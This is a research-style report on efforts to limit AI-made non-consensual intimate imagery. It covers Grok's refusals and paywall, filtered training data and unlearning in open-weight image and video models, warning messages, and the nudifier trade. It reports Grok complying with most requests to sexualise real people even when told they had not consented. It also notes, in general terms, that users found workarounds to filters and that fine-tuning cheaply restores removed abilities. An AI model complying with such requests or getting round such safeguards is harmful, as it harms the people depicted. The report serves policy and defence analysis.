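The new refusals had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The chatbot was much more permissive outside public posts. In a test described in LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented.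 It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Reuters could not tell whether the drop reflected a change by xAI, and it could easily be due to chance.

The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined, so a provider could refuse these requests without charging anybody. Rival chatbots' refusals are not completely reliable either. In a later test reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Gemini turned down one request but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

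### What the paid version of Grok still produced

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X after both changes. They used ten accounts to visit the page of Grok's replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve pictures from 50,041.

An open-weight AI model read each of these conversations and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for NCII and received it. One person then reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%. The researchers could not check whether the people depicted had consented, so even the lower figure is an estimate. The model rarely missed a case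 in a validation sample, but Fontana and colleagues say that another reviewer might have judged some of the flagged cases differently.

The cases continued throughout the five weeks. The share was in the low single digits of percent on most days and passed 6% on one. About 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women.

The 3% and the January figures come from studies that counted different things, so comparing them does not show that the restrictions had almost solved the problem.

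| Source | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Oh, in Nolan | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
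| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok met an explicit request for NCII | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The January studies judged only the images, while Fontana and colleagues also judged the requests and counted conversations instead of images. Some images that counted as sexualised in January would not have counted in March, so the fall from 65% to 3% exaggerates the change.

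Much of the fall is probably real, though. Bouchaud and AI Forensics both measured minimal attire, and the share fell from about half to under a tenth in two weeks. Fontana and colleagues' first pass flagged only 5.3% of conversations, even before false alarms were removed. Images also became a much smaller part of Grok's output. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts that mentioned Grok asked for an image, whereas in February and March only 2.5% of conversations contained one. These two figures aren't exactly comparable either, because one counts requests and the other counts delivered images.

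### Whether the paywall caused the fall

Nobody outside xAI can isolate the paywall's effect from these figures. Fontana and colleagues started collecting data more than a month after the paywall, and they say that without an earlier baseline they can't tell whether NCII rose or fell. Conger and colleagues attribute a significant fall in volume to the paywall, but the ban on revealing edits followed only five days later. In those five days two countries blocked Grok, regulators opened investigations, and a craze that had started around New Year may have been fading.

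AI Forensics found that the share of people shown in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, about when X announced the ban on revealing edits. The paywall alone probably didn't cause this drop, because a fee mostly changes how many people make pictures. For a fee to cut the share that much, subscribers would have had to be much less interested in undressing people than everyone else, which doesn't fit Ashley St. Clair's account of who was targeting her. AI Forensics thinks xAI had added some safeguards by then, which seems the likelier explanation and would mean that the refusals began before X announced them.

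A proper estimate of the paywall's effect would need daily counts from Grok's account, split into subscribers and non-subscribers, and counts from the app and website. Without the latter, a fall on X might only mean that users had moved to the website. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity, but nobody has published the number of such conversations before and after the paywall. X also rejected Fontana and colleagues' application for the access that EU law offers researchers.

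### Selling the feature or tracing its users

Critics said that the paywall amounted to selling the means of abuse, and Grok's response to people without a subscription supports them. When they asked for a picture, Grok replied that the feature was for subscribers and included a link to sign up, according to CNN. Someone who asked for a picture of a stranger undressed was in effect shown an advertisement. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction and left the capability in place. Henry Ajder, the deepfake expert, called a month's subscription "not a robust solution".

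CIR accepts that a fee alone turns harm into something people can buy, but thinks charging can also help limit misuse. Paying users are easier to trace, and those whose accounts X has closed will find it harder to return if each new account needs billing details. X also takes cryptocurrency, which weakens these effects, but CIR argues that casual users still face a much bigger obstacle when they have to pay in cryptocurrency than when the service is free.

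The data from February and March cast doubt on how much traceability limited misuse in practice. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20%, an average of roughly 34 cases each in a sample that covered only part of Grok's activity. If the paywall was working, all of them were subscribers who made these requests publicly under their own account names. Either X did not act on what it knew about them or its action did not deter them.

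X also had ways to find prolific misusers before it had their card details. CIR looked at the 20 accounts making the most requests in its sample from 7 January and found at least partial location data for 16. Knowing who its users are does little for a company that doesn't act on reports. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers reported intimate images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported through its form for non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright.

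Refusals address both complaints better. They apply to paying and non-paying users alike, and they don't put a price on the picture. The EU ban that followed the scandal likewise calls for technical safeguards rather than a fee. But refusals are hard to get right for the kind of request Fontana and colleagues found. About 60% of the cases involved making clothes more revealing, and 15% involved changing the material, for instance making a dress transparent. Users also sent a photograph of a woman with a photograph of a costume and asked Grok to combine them. A filter that looks for words like "naked" would miss many of these requests, so the provider has to check the photograph, the request and the result together.

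Simple filters could have blocked many abusive requests in January, when misusers had no reason to be careful about wording. More than half of the roughly 1,600 abusive requests that CIR collected in one hour repeated the same or similar phrases. But on the day the paywall began, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children. A provider therefore has to keep updating its filters as users learn to reword their requests.

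A fee could make refusals more effective if the provider were willing to close accounts. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, removing nine people would have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, and each would have needed a new $8-a-month subscription to start again.

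## Obstacles built into open-weight image and video models

People can run an open-weight model without an account, so its developer cannot close the accounts of the most prolific misusers, as X could with Grok. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Any friction has to come from the model itself or from what the developer releases with it.

### Licences and detachable filters

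Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked explicit pictures. Kamachee and colleagues judge that these offered no substantial barrier to misuse. A licence works only through p and F, the chance and size of a penalty, and nobody is watching people who generate pictures on their own computers. The classifier raises c, the cost of misuse, only slightly, because it is separate from the model and users can choose not to run it.

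Very few people have to make the small effort of removing an open-weight model's filter, because one person can publish a version without it for everyone else to download. On a hosted service, every misuser has to get past the filter.

Licences for video models do not appear to have worked better. Of the ten popular open-weight families that Kamachee and colleagues examined, five had licences that forbade making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Stable Video Diffusion was one of the five, and its licence has two sections on the subject. It still accounted for 46% of the search results for the ten families on three Reddit boards for explicit AI content, the largest share.

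### What the model never learned

Leaving explicit pictures out of the training data creates a larger obstacle. An image model learns from millions of captioned images, so one trained on few pictures of naked bodies should draw them badly. Someone who wants explicit pictures then has to fine-tune the model, which takes suitable images, computing time and some skill.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how filtering training data affects an image model before anyone fine-tunes it. They trained the same model several times on up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share of unsafe ones. They then gave each version 10,000 requests, nine-tenths of them written to provoke unsafe pictures. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, weapons, self-harm, sex and nudity.

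When users tried to get unsafe pictures, the model trained on the original data, 1.2% of which was unsafe, produced them 20.6% of the time. Removing every picture that a classifier had flagged cut this to 16.6% without measurably reducing image quality, while a training set that was 9.6% unsafe raised it to 26.4%. Harmless requests produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time regardless of the training data, so filtering affected only people who were seeking such pictures. It added very little friction for them, raising the number of attempts per unsafe picture from about five to six. The effect on nudity alone could be larger or smaller.

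Under stricter filtering, which discarded every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. The researchers suspect that the model was combining things it had learned separately. Fine-tuning the filtered model on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction that filtering had achieved.

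In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a related proposal, removing pictures of children from the training data so that a model cannot combine them with sexual content. They conclude that current methods give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones, and that filtering also makes the model worse at innocent subjects involving children.

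Filtering training data has worked better for specialist knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that removing whole fields of science from a language model's training text can produce durable safeguards, while removing simpler content such as toxic language does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, make a similar distinction between help with weapons and offensive text. Filtering probably works less well for nudity too, because a model that can draw people needs to learn little more to draw a nude, whereas a language model that has never read about dangerous viruses lacks many connected facts.

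### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's releases provide a test outside the laboratory. The company trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion on web pictures with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, writing that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", means explicit material). The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, gave no details about explicit training data, and Kamachee and colleagues think the company had resumed including some.

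They compared the three families on the model-sharing site Civitai by counting the fine-tuned models that carried an explicit tag and adding up the results of searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" among content made with each family.

| Family | Explicit training pictures | Explicit fine-tuned models | Explicit models per ordinary model | Explicit search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | Over 179,000 |
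| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Mostly filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | Over 300,000 |

The two large search totals are minimums because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, and the 300,000 for SDXL equals three searches at that limit. A picture that matches two of the words may count twice, but neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between these totals and 128.

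A more serious limitation is that the table counts explicit content, much of which may show no real person. Kamachee and colleagues assume that models used more for explicit content are also used more for NCII, and they acknowledge that some of the content is cartoons. Civitai has also banned models of real people, so its pages are least likely to show the tools most clearly intended for NCII.

The ratios in the table suggest that most of the 200-fold gap between 37,075 explicit models for 1.x and 186 for 2.x has little to do with explicit content. Dividing each explicit count by its ratio gives about 76,000 ordinary models for 1.x and about 930 for 2.x, so users had also built about 80 times as many ordinary models on the older family. If people had made explicit models from 2.x at the same rate per ordinary model as from 1.x, there would have been about 455 instead of 186. By that measure,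 the filter cut the number of explicit models by about 60%, and the rest of the gap comes from people avoiding 2.x in general.

### Why users avoided it

The filter may also have caused some of version 2.0's general unpopularity. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter drastically reduced the number of people in the data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people of any kind. Version 2.1, released two weeks after 2.0, still excluded adult content but filtered less aggressively.

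Users also complained about a change unrelated to the filter. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the request, and its training data included far fewer celebrities and artists. Requests for a picture in the style of the game artist Greg Rutkowski stopped working, for example. Mostaque denied that the company had deliberately removed artists, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Fortune (2022) reported that pictures of celebrities had also become harder to make. The change was therefore an obstacle, apparently an accidental one, to making fake nudes of celebrities.

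Most importantly, the 1.x models were still available. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune explicit content back into 2.0, and that adding material to a model is much easier than removing it. Hardly anyone seems to have done this, but people had no reason to adapt a filtered model while an unfiltered one was free, so the low number does not show that the work was difficult. If 1.x had never existed, the number of explicit models built on 2.x might have been far higher than 186.

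The comparison therefore shows that misusers avoided one filtered model, but it gives almost no evidence about total misuse. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures that rose during that period. ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, found that online threads about creating NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. In a 2023 report, Graphika, a social media analysis company, found that spam links to NCII services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of the year. For more than half a year in that period, the newest Stable Diffusion was a filtered model. Without the filter, the increases might have been the same or larger.

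Stability AI seems to have learned that filtering drives users away. SDXL, released only eight months after the backlash against filtering, has the highest ratio of explicit to ordinary models of the three families.

### A filtered model that misusers liked

Alibaba also claimed to have filtered the training data for its Wan 2.x video models, but people still adopted them for misuse. The Wan 2.1 technical report has one sentence on filtering, which states that the company scored all its training data for explicitness and removed inappropriate content. Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 62% of the explicit model variants on Civitai and a site that archives its models, and for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai. Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos there, so much of its lead in explicit video reflects its general popularity.

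Alibaba's filter may have been weak, or it may have worked until users fine-tuned the missing ability back in. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because it published no details and did not answer the researchers' questions. If the filter did work at first, Wan's popularity would explain why users took the trouble to undo it. Misusers who wanted convincing video had a reason to adapt the most popular free model, but no similar reason to adapt Stable Diffusion 2.x.

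If this is right, a moderate filter deters people mainly when a good unfiltered model is available, which is when it helps victims least. When the filtered model is the best one, misusers pay to adapt it, and the filter's value depends on how much that costs.

### Making a model forget, and making it hard to teach

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training by adjusting the weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted subject. Researchers call this unlearning. It costs much less than training a new model on cleaner data, but so far it has been easier to undo. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that an image model can regain a removed concept even when someone fine-tunes it on apparently unrelated pictures, so a hobbyist could weaken the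 safeguard by accident.

Some researchers have tried to make models that learn a forbidden subject poorly if anyone tries to teach it to them again. The best-known result for images comes from *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025). Kamachee and colleagues cite it as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit content, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The model could still learn harmless subjects.

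Abdalla and colleagues showed results at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, so 2,500 is the most they tested, not the point at which the defence failed. They also used one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 40 explicit images, half to build the defence and half to attack it. A determined attacker would have more images. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not guarantee full immunity.

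Independent testers have usually found such defences weaker than their inventors reported. Casper and colleagues, who looked mainly at language models, found that the strongest resistance confirmed by outside testing lasted several hundred training steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in image models. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, they report that the protection from four methods weakened greatly when conditions differed from those the defender had planned for, and that many protected models relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as unprotected ones.

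Researchers continue to propose stronger obstacles. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports reversing leading unlearning methods for image models and offers a more robust replacement. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a defence, mainly for language models, that slows harmful fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who can choose the training settings and has some money to spend.

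That assumption is realistic, because restoring the ability costs little. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure whether finding suitable training images is a real bottleneck. If restoring the ability costs $50 and the person who does it runs a nudifier with 10,000 customers, the obstacle adds half a cent per customer. Musser's large propagandist can spread the cost in the same way. For one person who wants one picture, $50 and an afternoon of learning might be enough to stop them, but only if nobody has shared a model with the ability already restored.

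Developers' own documents show little sign that they have tried these measures. None of the reports on the ten video model families mentions unlearning or a staged release, in which the developer watches how people use a hosted version before publishing the weights. None describes testing whether fine-tuning would bring out explicit content.

### The cat out of the bag

This supports an objection that Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Wan 2.x, Stable Video Diffusion and the old image models are already on people's computers. If one company makes its next model safer, misusers will use another company's model, and the first company will lose customers without reducing misuse. In the worked example, tool B is free and permanent, so raising the price of A does not change the total.

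Plenty of evidence supports the objection. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that many older models with no such filtering are still readily available. Newer models are not obviously better. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same requests to 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year.

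Kamachee and colleagues first reply that safeguards can reduce harm without being perfect. Many perpetrators are teenagers with few skills, and a small obstacle may be enough to stop them. The paper cites research on piracy, which found that hiding links to pirate sites increased legal sales even though the sites still existed. It also argues that safeguards keep harmful uses out of the mainstream and let the law target people who deliberately bypass the safeguards.

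The point about teenagers is true, but it doesn't apply well to open-weight models, because a fourteen-year-old does not usually download a model and fine-tune it. Somebody else does that and offers the model through a website, so the obstacle falls on the website's operator, who has more money and skill. The piracy evidence also applies poorly because it concerns making things harder to find. It supports having model-sharing sites remove harmful variants more than having developers filter their data.

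One argument for building in obstacles early is that the first widely available models shape what people expect, which tools hobbyists build and what a community considers normal. LAION-5B, the collection of web pictures behind the first Stable Diffusion models, appeared in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) makes the same point about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is still widely used.

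This history is good evidence that early choices last, but it also supports the opposing argument. If the 2022 models are still in use because they came first, a carefully designed model released today comes too late to replace them. The timing argument is strongest for a developer about to release the first good open model of a new kind, and much weaker for the tenth company to release an image generator.

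Old models eventually lose their appeal. SDXL drew more explicit search results than Stable Diffusion 1.x, or at least reached the display limit more often, which suggests that many people who make explicit pictures move to a better model when one appears. If nearly all the good new models were well filtered, these people would have to stay with older ones or pay to adapt the new ones, and the gap in quality would grow every year. One company cannot bring this about alone, as Stability AI discovered in 2022. The gap may not matter much for still pictures, because models from 2022 could already make convincing fakes. Video models are improving faster, so misusers stuck with last year's model would lose more.

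## Casual users, determined users and the services that help them

People who use a nudifier instead of adapting a model themselves meet few obstacles beyond the website's price and login page. If that website disappeared, their response would depend on who they are and how badly they want the picture. Researchers have only small, skewed samples to work with.

### Creators who were willing to talk

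*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports on interviews held between April and August 2025 with 28 adults who make sexual pictures, stories or audio with AI. Most of them belonged to an online community that forbids non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Three said they had made it anyway.

One of the three, who was bored with pornography, had used a nudifier and had also fine-tuned a model on photographs of a celebrity because nobody had shared a model of that person yet. Another trained a model on a folder of photographs of a stranger for a paying client, and never asked what the client did with it. The third, who tests AI systems for weaknesses, made sexual images of public figures and posted non-consensual intimate images (NCII) on social media with little or no explanation, supposedly to show that the models were unsafe. None of the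 three said they wanted to hurt anyone.

Committed hobbyists can enjoy some of the effort involved. One participant, who had not admitted to making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), described downloading perhaps 200 gigabytes a day to produce one to three images. Another sometimes got so absorbed in the technical side that they forgot the sexual purpose. In the cost model, part of the effort (c) has become part of the value (v), so making the task harder may not put these people off and could even attract them.

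Refusals can have a similar effect. One participant was writing stories and poetry with ChatGPT, got annoyed with its filters and went looking for communities devoted to uncensored AI. Redmiles told DiResta, Klonick and colleagues (2026) in the podcast *Consent in the Age of AI* that members of such communities teach each other and compress models to run on ordinary computers. This is slight evidence that broad filters push harmless users towards tools that make misuse easier, though the participant did not admit to any misuse.

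Three people cannot represent everyone who makes NCII. They volunteered for a study of something else, and one took the admission back when the interviewer asked about personal boundaries. The sample also leans towards people who spend hours a day on the hobby, so it mostly misses people who upload a single photograph to a nudifier. Mink and colleagues expect that removing nudifiers would do much less to stop people with these skills than to stop those who rely on them.

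The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) gives a darker account of motives, based on requests and discussions posted online. Sexual gratification and voyeurism were common, but control, power and a wish to humiliate the woman publicly seemed more fundamental. Both accounts are probably biased. People have good reason not to admit malice in an interview, and those who post abuse publicly may be more hostile than those who keep the pictures private.

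### How many are teenagers

Much of the evidence on age comes from schools. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using nudifiers on classmates, with at least 600 victims, according to figures cited in *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a paper on South Korea, describes a teacher who found fake sexual images of herself on a pupil's phone. It also describes a Telegram room for sexual deepfakes with more than 220,000 participants, but does not give their ages.

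Surveys give very different estimates of how many people have had fake intimate images made of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that this had happened to them. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young people said that it had happened to them before they turned 18. Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite that survey in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an investigation for Indicator, a publication about online deception. The gap could reflect the ages of the people surveyed or the wording of the questions, and many victims never find out that the images exist.

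Teenagers are clearly a large group among discovered cases, but none of these figures gives their share of all perpetrators. Schools are likely to overstate that share, because the pupil, the victim and the picture are all in the same place, whereas an adult who makes pictures at home may never be discovered.

### What a warning does

Experiments with decoy websites come closer to measuring how many people a very small obstacle will stop. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) set up a site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned 419 people who tried to visit it to five conditions, to test whether warning messages would turn them away. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, the researchers used this material as a stand-in for child abuse images because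 some research treats it as a step towards them. The register rates such warnings as effective, based on more than one study.

A sister experiment is closer to NCII. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, the decoy site offered men aged 18 to 32 free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned 528 men to three groups:

| What the men saw first | Share who tried to enter |
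|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| A text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal | 43% |
| The same warning with an animation | 38% |

The warnings turned away between 28% and 37% of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter. With about 176 men in each group, the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance, but the difference between a warning and no warning is too large to dismiss as chance.

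The message took seconds to read and blocked nothing, so it hardly changed c. It probably raised the men's estimate of p, the chance of a penalty, or F, its size, or made them think about what they were doing. Either way, a sizeable minority of those who wanted to enter were casual enough to give up after reading a few words. An image generator could show a similar notice at almost no cost before it edits a photograph of a real person.

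But roughly two-thirds of the men who would have entered without a warning still tried to enter after seeing one, and the experiment could not show whether those who turned back went to another site. The men had come for free pornography, offered in exchange for a woman's picture. Someone who has already chosen a victim may be harder to deter.

### Effort that only one person has to make

Even a determined misuser can rely on someone else's skill. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), people had downloaded the almost 35,000 deepfake model variants on public sites just under 15 million times, or about 430 times each on average.

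Some skilled people do the work for paying customers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for sexual content made with AI on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, including a new service that trains explicit AI models for customers. About 83% of the listings offered features that could be used to make deepfakes, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Over half of the sellers catered to OnlyFans, where people sell sexual content of themselves, so some of this work may be consensual.

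On the anonymous forum 4chan, strangers make sexual fakes of people for free. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 80,366 posts over 41 days from a board where people upload a photograph and ask for a fake. They found 16,876 requests, and three-quarters of the targets were not celebrities. About 23% of the requests got a result.

Sixty-one named accounts posted about a fifth of the 24,105 fake images and videos, and one account posted 780. Requests peaked when that account opened new threads. Some of the accounts seemed to be using the free pictures to advertise paid work, and some favoured requesters who gave the woman's name and their relationship to her. A small group may have posted an even larger share, because more than 90% of posts on the board were anonymous.

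Medeiros and colleagues studied a different 4chan board in the second half of 2025 and found replies with a result for only 62 of 17,702 requests, or 0.4%. Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if any fake in the same thread showed the same face, while Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies, and their software missed some of those. Both studies found that most requests went unanswered, so volunteers are a bottleneck. Someone without skills who asks a stranger has to wait and has a poor chance of success.

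People whose requests fail can learn to make the pictures themselves. Among 172 named users who posted fakes on the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 71 had begun in another role, and 40 of those 71 had previously exchanged posts with someone who was teaching others. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that these teachers help turn onlookers into creators. That is plausible, but the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of people who talked to a teacher and never made anything.

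### What nudifiers charge and earn

Nudifier sites remove both the wait and the need to learn. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) audited 20 of them in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the team put the average price at $0.64, compared with $87.50 for a commissioned video on the now-closed MrDeepfakes. This comparison exaggerates the fall in price because a video takes more work than a picture, but the sites are still cheap. Kolina Koltai of the investigative outlet Bellingcat told Brangham and Lane, in *Authorities struggle to stop AI tools generating nude images without consent*, that a convincing fake takes "a dollar and five minutes".

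That is about what tool A cost in the worked example, where even people who were only curious were willing to pay. Most nudifiers also offer a few free pictures before they charge, so a teenager without a bank card can still get one.

Estimates of the trade's size depend on what counts as a nudifier. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 in 2026, with more than 40 million monthly visitors in total and 9 million for the largest. Its list includes face-swapping and image-editing tools that lack safeguards, so many of the visitors may have come for something harmless, and a person who used three sites may count three times. Indicator used a narrower list and found just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudifiers in October 2025, up 4% from six months earlier. One well-known site had nearly 2 million visits that month, more than twice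 its earlier average.

Indicator estimated the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. If customers spent all of that at the average price Gibson and colleagues reported, they would buy about 56 million pictures a year, not counting free ones. Koltai thinks most operators are in the business for the money and would move on to something else if the money stopped.

### Why a barrier on suppliers reaches further

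Services that adapt models for users are a better target for friction than the users themselves. An operator can spread the cost of adapting a model over thousands of customers, making it tiny for each one, but a barrier to payment affects every customer.

Friction can also stop determined customers, because casual ones help to pay for the service. Suppose a nudifier costs $25,000 a month to run and has 10,000 customers who each spend $5 a month. If it can no longer accept card payments and 60% of its customers will not switch to cryptocurrency, its monthly revenue falls from $50,000 to $20,000. The operator closes the site, and the 4,000 people who were willing to pay in cryptocurrency lose it too.

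Customers could then go to a rival, though, and might keep it in business. Real running costs may also be far lower than $25,000. The argument works best when a supplier withdraws from all the nudifiers at once, which has rarely happened.

### What happened when suppliers acted

In late 2025, the largest technology companies had not fully withdrawn their services from nudifier sites. Of the ten leading nudifiers that Indicator tracked, five used Cloudflare and six let visitors log in with a Google account. The steady traffic to these sites therefore does not show that withdrawing services is ineffective. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in 2026 that the sites still depended on a small number of hosting arrangements, although connected groups of operators run many of the sites and can use those connections to evade enforcement.

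Services have also adapted how they take payment. In 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some nudifiers took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many sites displayed the logos of familiar payment companies to reassure customers, then often sent the transaction through a cryptocurrency intermediary. If the intermediary accepts an ordinary card, the customer may barely notice the difference, and the barrier mostly affects the operator.

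Advertising has been harder to stop. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on nudifier advertisements, but it ran more than 25,000 of them that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. At least 4,431 had appeared since 4 December. Some seemed to lead to services that never delivered the promised picture, so scams may also make these images harder to get.

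Advertisements bring in only a small part of the traffic to nudifier sites. Among the ten most visited sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list, 52% of visits were direct, 25% came from search engines, 16% from links on other sites, 4% from social media and 3% from display advertisements. Removing nudifiers from search results would probably not affect most people who already know the address, but it could make the sites harder for newcomers to find. They are easy to find at present. 404 Media reported on a study in which searches for three obvious terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing always returned at least one such tool in the first 20 results, and on Bing the tools came first.

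Nudifiers also reward users for recruiting others. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes one service that claimed its partners had earned $2.6 million, a figure Graphika could not verify. In six Reddit communities that Medeiros and colleagues studied, two-thirds of the users who mentioned a nudifier also posted a referral link, which can earn them free credits. In October 2025 the most mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints.

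This is one of the clearest responses on record, but the nudifier itself made the change, and some of its promoters moved to other apps. Reddit mentions also do not measure how many pictures people make. The case suggests much of the promotion depends on small rewards, which a payment company or a forum could make harder to earn.

When a service is no longer available, its users can find a replacement almost immediately. After one nudifier disappeared from Telegram, a Reddit user complained about losing unused credits and asked whether it would return, and another user replied with a referral link to an alternative. Losing prepaid credits is a small penalty, and it might make some customers reluctant to pay in advance again.

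App stores have had more visible success. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find nudifiers in Apple's and Google's stores with ordinary search terms. By June, they could no longer find them with the same searches. Nobody has measured how many users went to websites instead, but casual users who would only have looked in an app store might have given up.

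Pressure on a host can also affect skilled creators, who do not need nudifiers. Moderators of the communities in the interview study told Redmiles that members resisted rules against NCII, sometimes objecting that nobody should judge their tastes. It helped to point out that the platform's terms of service forbade NCII, so the community could lose its place on the platform, and that sharing NCII might have legal consequences under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Members had a reason to accept the rules because they wanted to keep the community, although three of the 28 people interviewed had still made NCII.

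Most of the Telegram bots that make fake nudes, and some websites that do the same, accept Telegram Stars, a digital currency that avoids the usual payment checks. People can buy Stars through Apple's App Store and Google Play, so Apple and Google may still be handling payments for nudifiers they removed from their search results.

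## Bans on deepfake sites, models and nudification apps

The companies that stopped working with nudifiers mostly did so after press coverage or pressure from officials, and they can reverse that decision. A ban is meant to reach the companies that ignore bad publicity. Since 2025, legislators and some companies have banned sharing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), posting AI models that imitate real people, and tools that undress people in images. The best data researchers have is on sharing.

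### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks. The Act became law on 19 May 2025, and the removal duty began a year later.

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest known sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House vote. It had opened a week after Reddit banned a board devoted to such deepfakes. According to its closing notice, it closed because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. Some press coverage linked the withdrawal to the new law, but this is unconfirmed.

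Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as a single event and measure weekly activity on three forums that stayed open. Their data run from November 2024 to September 2025, covering about 25 weeks before the vote and 23 after it.

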